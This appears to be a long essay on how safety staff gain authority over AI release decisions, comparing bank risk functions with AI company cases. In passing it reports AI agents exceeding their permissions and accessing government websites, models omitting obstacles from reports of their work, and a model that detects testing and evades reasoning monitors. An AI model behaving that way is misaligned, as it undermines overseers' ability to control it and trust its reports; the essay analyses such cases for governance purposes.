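Credit Suisse experienced both versions of this danger. The new head of the business's risk unit knew Archegos better than almost anyone else at the bank, and repeatedly weakened or delayed measures against it. The credit risk department was independent but lacked some of the detail it needed. The bank also had a specialist team that managed losses from clients who might default. That team had the right expertise and no responsibility for the Archegos account, but nobody asked it to assess the account as a whole.

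A large AI company probably has such people too. A researcher who trained last year's model, or who works on a different product, can follow the technical argument but hasn't spent the past six months on this launch. The 2011 bank guidance allowed a similar division of work. The builders should supply the facts, but someone else should choose the questions and judge how serious the answers are.

Some organizations outside the companies are also competent to judge a model's safety. METR did not build Opus 4, but it knew enough about training to ask the question that exposed Anthropic's mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes simulations in which the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had chances to sabotage the work.

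Outside evaluators still depend on developers for much of their information. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had planned to interview several employees to check the company's other answers but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. Further interviews with the people who ran the training might have uncovered another misunderstanding like the one about the reasoning text.

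## Seniority: who must listen, and who can say no

The Credit Suisse analyst who recognised much of the danger in Archegos lacked the seniority to set its margin. But a job title is a poor guide to whether someone can stop a release. A chief safety officer with the right to block a release may never use it because she expects the chief executive to replace her for using it. A mid-level researcher whom the chief executive trusts may stop a launch with a short message.

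### The right to decide and the power to decide

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. The boss has the formal authority. If she learns enough, she picks the project she likes most, whatever the subordinate prefers. If only the subordinate learns enough, she approves his recommendation, because their interests overlap and a blind choice could be disastrous. He then controls the decision without any right to make it. The chance of this is:

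*chance that the boss is uninformed × chance that the subordinate is informed*

The subordinate's effort depends on how often he expects his advice to matter. In a simple version of the model, he becomes informed exactly as often as the boss stays uninformed. The figures below are invented.

| Boss is informed | Subordinate is informed | Subordinate's advice decides | At least one is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
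| 20% | 80% | 64% | 84% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 76% |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 76% |

An executive who studies three times as many decisions herself can therefore leave the company less informed, because her staff stop looking for information. In the model, this is the drawback of close control, whereas the drawback of delegation is that the subordinate sometimes chooses what suits him.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that subordinates have more real authority when their boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent, because she then has less time to study it. A good reputation helps too, since it makes a subordinate easier to trust. Having several bosses can also help, because each may leave the checking to the others.

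A chief executive deciding on an AI release has at least two sets of advisers, the product team and the safety staff, who may disagree. She depends more on advisers when she is overloaded or short of time, and which of them she follows depends largely on what happens if she does nothing. A lack of time favours the product team if the launch will go ahead unless she stops it, and the safety staff if the launch needs a safety officer's signature.

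Suppose she does study the matter. She will probably overrule the safety staff when:

*gain from launching on time > expected harm as she sees it + cost of overruling them*

Say an on-time launch is worth $50 million to the company. The executive deciding whether to launch thinks there is a 5% chance that the staff are right about a flaw that would cost the company $400 million, so the expected harm is $20 million. She will launch unless overruling the staff would be worse for her or the company than losing $30 million. Better evidence raises her estimate of the harm. The seniority of the staff affects what happens if she overrules them. Overruling a junior tester who has sent a worried email has almost no consequences for her, but after overruling someone senior she might have to explain herself to the board or lose a colleague she needs.

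### How two risk teams gained influence

Formal standing explained little of the difference in risk managers' influence at two British banks that Hall, Mikes and Millo followed for several years. *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015) calls the banks Saxon and Anglo to protect their identities. The two risk functions looked similar on paper, but Saxon's risk managers became involved in important decisions across the bank, while Anglo's had little influence outside their technical speciality.

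The researchers attributed much of the difference to "toolmaking", or how risk managers built and adapted the reports, models and scenarios that other people used to make decisions. Saxon's risk managers made tools that executives could follow, and stayed personally involved in explaining the results. Anglo's tools were harder for non-specialists to use. *How Experts Gain Influence* (2013), a related Harvard Business Review article by the same researchers, added that successful experts looked for new problems where their knowledge might help, and learned from the people they advised.

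An AI company's safety staff could do something similar with a test report. An executive can easily understand that a new agent exceeded its permissions in 12 of 1,000 tasks, compared with four for the model already on sale. She still needs a tester to tell her that the tasks were easy and that customers will set harder ones. If the company reduced the result to a green or red light on a dashboard, the product team could work towards a green light without speaking to the tester.

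The researchers studied only two banks, and they looked at the risk managers' influence, not the quality of their advice. A risk manager who has become useful to executives may also avoid unwelcome conclusions so that she keeps being invited to meetings. But the comparison shows that staff can gain real authority without a promotion. Doing so takes time, so a team that the company reorganises every year will find it difficult.

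### Lehman Brothers and Goldman Sachs

Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, had a chief risk officer and formal limits on risk, including a cap on how much it was prepared to lose in a year. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse, reported in 2010 that Lehman had raised this cap three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. Between May and August 2007 it also left some of its largest risks out of the calculation. Management treated the limits as guidance that it could change when a deal would exceed them. Lehman's stress tests, which simulated losses in a crisis, omitted many of its property investments and its commitments to finance takeovers.

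Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's chief risk officer, and Michael Gelband, who ran its fixed-income business, both warned against taking too much risk, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Gelband left in 2007. Lehman moved Antoncic to a post dealing with regulators and gave her job to the finance chief. Gelband ran one of the firm's main sources of profit and had more standing than almost any risk officer, but neither his rank nor Antoncic's was enough to change the strategy of rapid growth that the chief executive, Richard Fuld, had chosen.

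Valukas did not conclude that exceeding the limits was unlawful, because he thought the decisions fell within the freedom US law gives managers to make business judgements, even bad ones. He also found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, Lehman's supervisor, knew about the breaches and tolerated them.

Goldman Sachs, a rival investment bank, also held large amounts of mortgage securities in 2006. That December, its mortgage desk lost money for ten trading days in a row. The losses were small, but David Viniar, the finance chief, called a meeting of traders, risk managers and controllers, who check the value of what traders hold. According to Joe Nocera's New York Times Magazine article *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), the group reviewed the positions and agreed to get "closer to home", meaning the firm would reduce its exposure to mortgages. Over the following months, Goldman sold securities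 and bought protection against a fall in their value.

Rank alone cannot explain why Goldman acted. Its chief risk officer, Craig Broderick, reported to Viniar rather than to the chief executive or the board, which would look weak on an organisation chart.

| | Lehman Brothers | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| What staff questioned | A growth strategy the chief executive had chosen | Positions that had begun to lose money |
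| Evidence | Breached limits and a judgement about the future | Small losses on the firm's books every day |
| Ways to retreat | Few, because property and loan commitments were hard to sell | Many, because traders could sell or hedge most positions |
| Support at the top | The chief executive wanted to grow | The finance chief called the meeting himself |
| Response | Raised the limits and moved the risk officer | Cut the exposure |

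Goldman's controllers valued positions daily and did not have to accept the traders' prices, so losses on those positions appeared in the accounts before anyone had settled the argument about house prices. Goldman also gave control staff similar prestige to traders, and some people moved between the two jobs. This made the controllers' questions harder to dismiss, though it could equally have made them too friendly with the traders.

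The comparison makes Goldman look better than it should, because its control staff protected the firm but not everyone who dealt with it. Goldman kept selling mortgage securities to clients while it bet against the market, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a US government claim that it had misled investors about one such product. Influential safety staff at an AI company could likewise protect the company but not outsiders.

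Of the two, Lehman's situation is closer to a typical AI release. Staff object to a plan that leaders have already chosen, their evidence concerns harm that has not happened, and the company cannot easily reverse the release once it has published a model's weights. There is also no early warning like the other firm's ten days of small losses before a model's new dangerous capability causes harm.

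### Google's Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard because they thought it made false and dangerous statements. Google was in a hurry because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November and Google had announced Bard in February. Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the New York Times reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) that, according to people they spoke to, Jen Gennai, the director of the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

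Gennai gave a different account, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Senior leaders from product, research and business then decided on a limited release. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to adults in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list, and labelled it an experiment.

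Employees besides the two reviewers also had concerns about Bard. Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported in April that employees testing it had called it a "pathological liar". In a February internal message seen by nearly 7,000 people, one employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Others said its answers about landing a plane or scuba diving could get people killed.

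Google's account is plausible, and the limits on the first release suggest that criticism had some effect. A director may also have good reasons to correct her staff. But if Gennai is right that reviewers could describe dangers but were not supposed to recommend for or against the launch, their lack of influence was part of the procedure. The senior leaders may also have decided without reading the recommendation in the reviewers' own words.

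Anyone who can edit an objection before it reaches the decision-makers has a kind of veto over it, even if no policy mentions one. Google could have avoided this and kept Gennai's right to disagree by having her attach her corrections to the original assessment. The leaders would then have seen both views and could have asked the reviewers to defend theirs.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

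In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the team still existed and had separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial on 18 August.

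The accounts disagree about whether a team still exists, but both describe work divided by subject. For safety staff, it matters more who can combine the findings and whether that person can resist a product executive. OpenAI says Jain is the person who combines them. A cyber specialist may think a model's hacking skills are manageable, and a colleague may think the same of its ability to improve AI systems, even though the two abilities together are much more dangerous. Somebody senior has to notice the combined risk and have time to act on it.

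There are reasonable arguments for the change. Experts who work beside engineers hear about problems earlier, and warnings sent to a central team can pile up without anyone acting on them. But experts who sit with a product team may come to depend on its managers for interesting work and good reviews, even if they formally report to someone else.

Turnover is a more definite problem. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's previous head of safety, left in July, when the company merged safety into research. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had recruited from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved after about five months to work on AI systems that improve themselves. If influence grows with reputation, as Aghion and Tirole argued, replacing the leaders weakens a safety function for a while, even if the successors are excellent and every job keeps its rank.

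OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, days after the reported change. This counts against the strongest criticism, that the company had lost the ability to restrain itself. But we can infer little about the new arrangement from the slowdown, because much of the evidence and preparation probably came from the old one.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Jain gave the reasons in a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. OpenAI had succeeded in making the model less lazy, so that it kept working when it met an obstacle. But Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds. An agent that tries harder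 to finish a task may also be more willing to use a password without permission.

This is the clearest public case of an AI company withholding a finished model after its own tests, and it supports the view that OpenAI's safety staff have influence. The Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers". The stated faults were specific, and the head of safety systems explained them. OpenAI also gave up a planned launch in a market where it competes closely with Anthropic.

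However, several other things could have produced the same decision:

- **Recent incidents.** The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. A new agent with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend.
- **Political scrutiny.** AI executives, including OpenAI's president, were due to meet President Trump the next day.
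- **A chief executive who already agreed.** Altman had publicly joined calls to slow down, so safety staff may have been recommending what he wanted to do anyway.
- **A cheaper alternative.** OpenAI launched a less expensive model at about the same time, so it still had something new to sell.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Business customers do not want an agent that oversteps its instructions and then gives an unreliable account of its work, so product managers might have wanted to hold it back even if OpenAI had employed no safety staff.

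These explanations can all be true. The incidents may have made Altman more cautious, which may have helped Jain's team win an argument it would have lost in June. In that case, some of the staff's influence came from events, and that part can disappear when the news improves.

If almost any management would have withheld a model, the decision to withhold it is weak evidence of who influenced it. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that OpenAI's safety staff are equally likely to be influential or weak. If they are influential, the company has an 80% chance of withholding a model like this. If they are weak, but leaders are under heavy pressure to be careful, the chance might be 60%. The decision then raises the observer's belief that staff are influential only from 50% to 57%. Without that pressure, a company with weak safety staff might withhold such a model just 10% of the time, and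 the same decision would raise the belief to 89%. The percentages are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

The best evidence of Jain's authority would be that an executive wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra but gave way to Jain. Neither the Associated Press nor CBS News names such an executive. If everyone at OpenAI thought the model was not good enough, no one had to overrule a colleague.

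Outside researchers welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the staff set a demanding standard or an easy one.

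### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it held back the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Anthropic was days away from listing its shares, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

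If the September decision rested on a firm standard, the new model should have been clearly better on the two points Jain named. The public evidence is mixed. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra and a smaller model, Sol, performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent might say it had finished a financial model without mentioning that it could not open one of the source files. How a model reports its work was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

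This does not show that OpenAI lowered its standard. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than the withheld model on both points. OpenAI may require a new model to behave roughly as well overall as the one it replaces, which would allow a small decline in one area. It also strengthened its monitoring and restricted access to the version with fewer limits on cyber tasks.

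Other results gave safety staff grounds to object. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, credited OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but doubted that its monitoring would remain useful for long.

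It is not publicly known whether anyone inside OpenAI objected. The delay gave staff seven more weeks and probably a better model, which is a real change in a release decision. OpenAI would provide stronger evidence of seniority by publishing the results it required on scope and reporting, with the scores of both versions. Outsiders could then see whether the staff who said no in September were also free to say no in November.

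### Can numbers replace rank?

Staff who lack rank can act together, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 to reverse a decision by the board, the company's highest formal authority. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

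In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over the chief executive but turned out to have little real authority. Their model explains real authority by who has the information, but the staff did not know more than the directors about why the board had acted. The staff had power because overruling them could have left OpenAI without employees, and the board with almost nothing to govern.

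The conditions were unusually favourable for the signatories. They had a single demand that the board could meet in a day. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made their threat to leave believable. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a company valuation of around $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

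The letter was not a safety objection. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale, as summarised by OpenAI, found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Nearly the whole company united to restore a leader and protect a share sale, but safety staff petitioning to delay a profitable model would be asking many of the same people to act against their own finances. The episode also showed later directors that removing a popular chief executive can fail, which weakens the most serious sanction behind any safety objection.

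Staff have sometimes won against a company's commercial interest. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees too had one clear demand, and the contract was worth little compared with Google's other revenue, whereas giving up a flagship AI model would cost a company far more.

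Objecting together is safer than objecting alone. For the researcher in the earlier example, objecting alone had an expected cost of $200,000. If 50 colleagues sign the same objection, the company can hardly dismiss them all, so her risk of dismissal might fall from 10% to 1%, and the expected cost to $20,000. With a 5% chance of success, objecting would then be worthwhile if she valued success at $400,000 or more, down from $4 million. The first few signatories are hard to find because they face most of the risk before the others join. They could reduce that risk by agreeing to hide all names from management until 50 people have signed.

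If 50 employees sign a letter and all rely on the same test, an error in that test undermines the whole letter. An executive may reasonably give more weight to the one specialist who ran the test than to the 49 colleagues who read about it. The number of signatures indicates how strongly staff feel and how damaging it might be to ignore them, but it is much less useful as evidence that a particular model is unsafe.

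General appeals are even harder to connect to a release. In July 2026, staff collectively raised concerns in *Pacing the Frontier* about the speed of development, and by September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace. But the Hugging Face breach also happened in July, and it could have changed the executives' minds on its own.

By late November, disagreement inside both companies had become more serious. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with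 how serious the risks were.

The two dozen sources were a small part of two large companies, and some of them worked elsewhere. They also disagreed about whether researchers could solve the control problem. Unlike the OpenAI staff in 2023, they made no shared demand, set no deadline and did not publicly threaten to leave. An executive can answer such a debate with a general promise to be careful. People who worry about safety disagree even about keeping models inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an unreleased model's breach of Hugging Face supports this.

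The employees had some support from senior people. Anthropic said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the development of the most powerful systems until researchers had reliable ways to control them, as Exame reported. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. A chief scientist can take a proposal to the chief executive without collecting signatures, and his support may help worried staff more than another hundred signatures would. But Pachocki proposed a limit for the whole industry, and OpenAI did not commit to stopping alone. The day after he published the proposal, the company began offering ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol.

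## Access: information, time and a route to the board

A chief scientist can usually get the information he wants about a model and take concerns directly to the chief executive. More junior safety staff depend on the company for both. They need four things, any of which can be missing even when the others are in place: information about the model, time to raise concerns before the company commits itself, resources for testing, and a way to reach someone above the executive whose plan they are challenging.

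| Missing part | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sight of the facts | Testers have two months, plenty of computers and a director's phone number, but nobody tells them that the model will be able to send emails from customers' accounts. |
| Time | Testers know exactly what the product will do, but they receive the final version on Thursday and the launch is on Monday. |
| Resources | Testers get the model early, but can afford only 50 trials of a task on which it fails once in 1,000. |
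| A route | Testers find the fault and document it well, but the report goes to the head of product, who keeps it. |

In the third case, 50 trials have about a 5% chance of showing the fault at least once. With 5,000 trials, the chance would be above 99%.

Staff usually notice when they lack time or computers, and they can complain if they have a good route to the board. Missing information is harder to notice, because testers who have never heard of the email function have no reason to ask about it.

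### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in its Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. The office had traded credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. The net face value of these contracts grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and from recorded phone calls. The London traders involved refused interviews, so their side comes mostly from their emails and calls.

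JPMorgan limited the office's "value at risk", an estimate of the daily loss it should exceed on about one day in 20, to $95 million. The limit for the whole bank was $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the office's trades broke both limits, and the bank stayed above its own for four days. Under the bank's rules, a business that broke a limit had to reduce its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit granted an exception.

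On 23 January, risk-reporting staff asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They explained by email that the office was about to get a new risk model, which would cut its risk estimate by 44%. Both men replied "I approve". Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds".

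JPMorgan's new model cut the estimate for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's model reviewers had found operational and mathematical problems and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set deadlines or completed the fixes. The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months. This time a trading manager told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The developer then ran the model himself, entering data into spreadsheets by hand because he had never received enough money for an automated system.

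The bank also left the office's limit at $95 million, although someone had recommended lowering it to $70 million to match the new model. The traders therefore had room to take much more risk. On 6 April the new model put the office's value at risk at $68 million, while the old one would have shown $192 million. The portfolio lost $415 million on 10 April.

JPMorgan told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it had not changed the model to let traders take more risk, and its analysts had concluded that the old one exaggerated the risk. They may have believed this. But Dimon accepted in testimony to Congress that the new model had allowed the office to take more risk, and in May the bank went back to the old one. Another measure, which estimated losses over a very bad year, had shown in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion, a figure that a risk manager in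 the office called "garbage".

### Who knew what at JPMorgan

Between January and April the office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and the bank reported the breaches to managers. The facts that would have explained the breaches reached them much less reliably. Hogan had approved the higher limit in January, yet he said he did not know the size or nature of the portfolio until he read about it in the press in April. By then the traders had been understating its losses for weeks by choosing favourable prices within the market range. On 16 March they reported losses of $161 million for the year, when prices in the middle of the range would have shown losses of $593 million.

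The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, had a similar problem. JPMorgan had not told it that the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011. In late January 2012 the bank told the agency that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then tripled it. In February and March the bank left important data about the office out of its standard reports. It did send the OCC the breach reports and advance notice of the new model, but the agency asked no questions about either. Access to a risk estimate is of limited use if nobody explains how it was produced. Dimon, too, had been told that the estimate would fall, but he needed someone independent of the traders to tell him whether the risk would also fall.

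The office's senior market risk officer, Peter Weiland, might have been that person. Ina Drew, who ran the office, had hired him in 2008, and at first he reported to her. In 2009, under pressure from regulators, the bank gave him a direct line to its chief risk officer, so on paper he could raise concerns about Drew's traders without going through her. When investigators asked whether this had made a practical difference, he answered "Not really". Drew still wrote his performance review for 2010. He also said that enforcing the limits was not his job.

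An AI company could repeat the mistake made with the new risk model by replacing a test of dangerous capability just after an AI model fails it. The new test might well be better. To find out, the company could run both tests for several months and act on the stricter result until safety staff had explained why the results differed.

### The GPT-4 test in India

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company then continued to test and improve it. OpenAI released the model to the public in March 2023. Between those dates, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tried the model on people in India through its search engine, Bing.

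Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that GPT-4 was tested in India without users' knowledge. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release, but the test went ahead without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against going ahead.

The joint board formally had more power than OpenAI's present Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But the board could not use that power if Microsoft could start a trial without submitting it for review. If OpenAI did advise against the trial, somebody there knew about it in advance, yet the directors did not learn of it in time.

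The directors learned of the Indian test by chance when, according to the Wall Street Journal, an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting. Altman had been at the meeting and had not told them about it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also reports this, but adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The employee's remark may therefore have contributed to his dismissal about a year later, but it came too late to affect the test.

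OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the earliest known complaint from India. Helen Toner, then a director, said that nobody told the board in advance and that it learned of the release on Twitter (Business Insider, *OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter, ex-board member says*, 2024). OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so its executives may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. But if a board hears only about what the chief executive considers important, it cannot check whether he has left out something it should know.

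A regular meeting between directors and the head of safety, without the chief executive, would be a more reliable route to the board than a conversation after a board meeting. Directors have reason not to take calls from every worried employee, since they would soon be managing the company themselves. A monthly meeting avoids most of that problem, as long as the head of safety passes on objections she disagrees with.

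NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defending trials of this kind: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He was right that ordinary users find faults that testers miss. The Indian trial did produce a warning when someone complained on a Microsoft support site on 23 November 2022 that the chatbot was misbehaving. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* says users reported very similar behaviour when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot more widely the following February. Either the complaint never reached the people who planned the launch, or they did not think it worth a delay.

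### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about a year before the update that worried some of its testers. The release was the company's first major chance to apply its new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people quoted in a Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal also published, said members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet the launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

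A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team confirmed to the Post that the evaluations took a week, while the Wall Street Journal later reported nine days. Both figures refer to the catastrophic-risk tests that the launch depended on, which were run on a late version of the model. They are consistent with OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outside testers had access over several months, because those testers worked on successive versions.

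The representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

Both sides may be right. Staff had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could start as soon as they had the model. A prepared team can do a lot in a week. But the results also need careful thought, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time for it. The employees expected the model to pass, so we cannot tell from this episode what OpenAI would have done with an alarming result three days before launch.

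In April the representative had agreed on a "fallback plan" with OpenAI's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because an objector would only have had to persuade leaders to change the model, not to delay the launch.

### Why an objection weakens as launch approaches

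A delay is worthwhile only while the expected harm from a flaw exceeds the cost of waiting. As launch approaches, that cost rises even if the evidence of danger stays the same. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause $400 million in harm gives an expected harm of $20 million. The costs of delay below are invented.

| When staff object | Cost of delay | Chance of a flaw that would justify it |
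|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before launch, with nothing announced | $2 million | 0.5% |
| After the company announces a date | $10 million | 2.5% |
| After large customers plan around that date | $30 million | 7.5% |
| Three days before a rival's launch | $60 million | 15% |

With the same evidence, the testers win the argument in the first two cases but not in the last two. An executive who refuses them at the end may be weighing the consequences correctly. The company's mistake was making promises before it had the test results.

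Rivals' launch dates matter because public attention is limited. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, one day before Google opened its annual developer conference, so even a short delay would have meant competing with Google's announcements. Executives can also have a personal stake in keeping to a plan. Altman announced adult mode before warning his staff, so by the time they could object, dropping the plan would have embarrassed him. A launch party is easy to cancel, but testers who are invited to one learn which answer their colleagues expect.

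The fallback plan greatly changes this calculation. If launching the older version would cost $6 million in lost sales and a delay would cost $60 million, a 1.5% chance of the flaw justifies switching to the older version, provided it does not have the same flaw. Safety staff who cannot move a launch date may therefore do better to negotiate a fallback while everyone is still calm.

Early objections are easier to answer, because eight weeks before launch the final model may not exist and a developer can fairly reply that further training will remove the problem. Testing has to continue until close to launch, but the company can avoid committing to a firm date before then. It could announce a season instead of a day, or make delivery conditional on the safety tests in its customer contracts. Competitors might then get more attention, but that usually does the company less harm than breaking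 a promise.

### Computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. The company promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests.

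OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, puts the team's share of compute at 1–2%.

The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, a share of 1–2% was on schedule, and OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months, before the large final share was due. The promise also covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's total had later tripled, 20% of the original amount would have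 been less than 7% of the new total.

Resources also depended on seniority. The sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough political capital to get computing power for the team. He had supported the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and he stopped working at the company afterward. Five sources said the shortage of computing power then grew worse, and another said it had existed from the beginning.

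Superalignment did long-term research and did not test models for release, so its lack of chips probably did not change any launch at the time. Product teams may have had requests refused too, and without their refusal rate nobody can tell whether OpenAI treated its safety researchers worse. The case is better evidence about how companies promise computing power to safety staff. Release testers draw on the same pool of computing power, and they need it most in the weeks when engineers are using it to finish the model. A company could promise them a fixed number of chip-hours for each release, to use without asking the executive whose product they are testing. Staff could check within a month whether the company had kept that promise, which they could not do with a percentage spread over four years.

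### When employees use the model first

A release review comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company. Employees can start using a new model to write code or search internal files well before customers get access. No decision about a public launch could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, for instance.

Internal use also makes a later objection less likely to succeed. If 500 engineers rely on a model every day, withdrawing it would disrupt much of their work. A month without an accident is some evidence of safety, but people may also mistake it for proof. The engineers were trying to get their work done, whereas a criminal with access to the same model would try to make it do damage.

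Companies and lawmakers have begun to move reviews earlier. OpenAI requires a safety review before internal deployment and, for models at the Critical level, safeguards during development. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

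Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also approves development decisions. But the company's separate analysis of a model is due only at public deployment, so an employee who objects to internal use may have to do so before that analysis is written.

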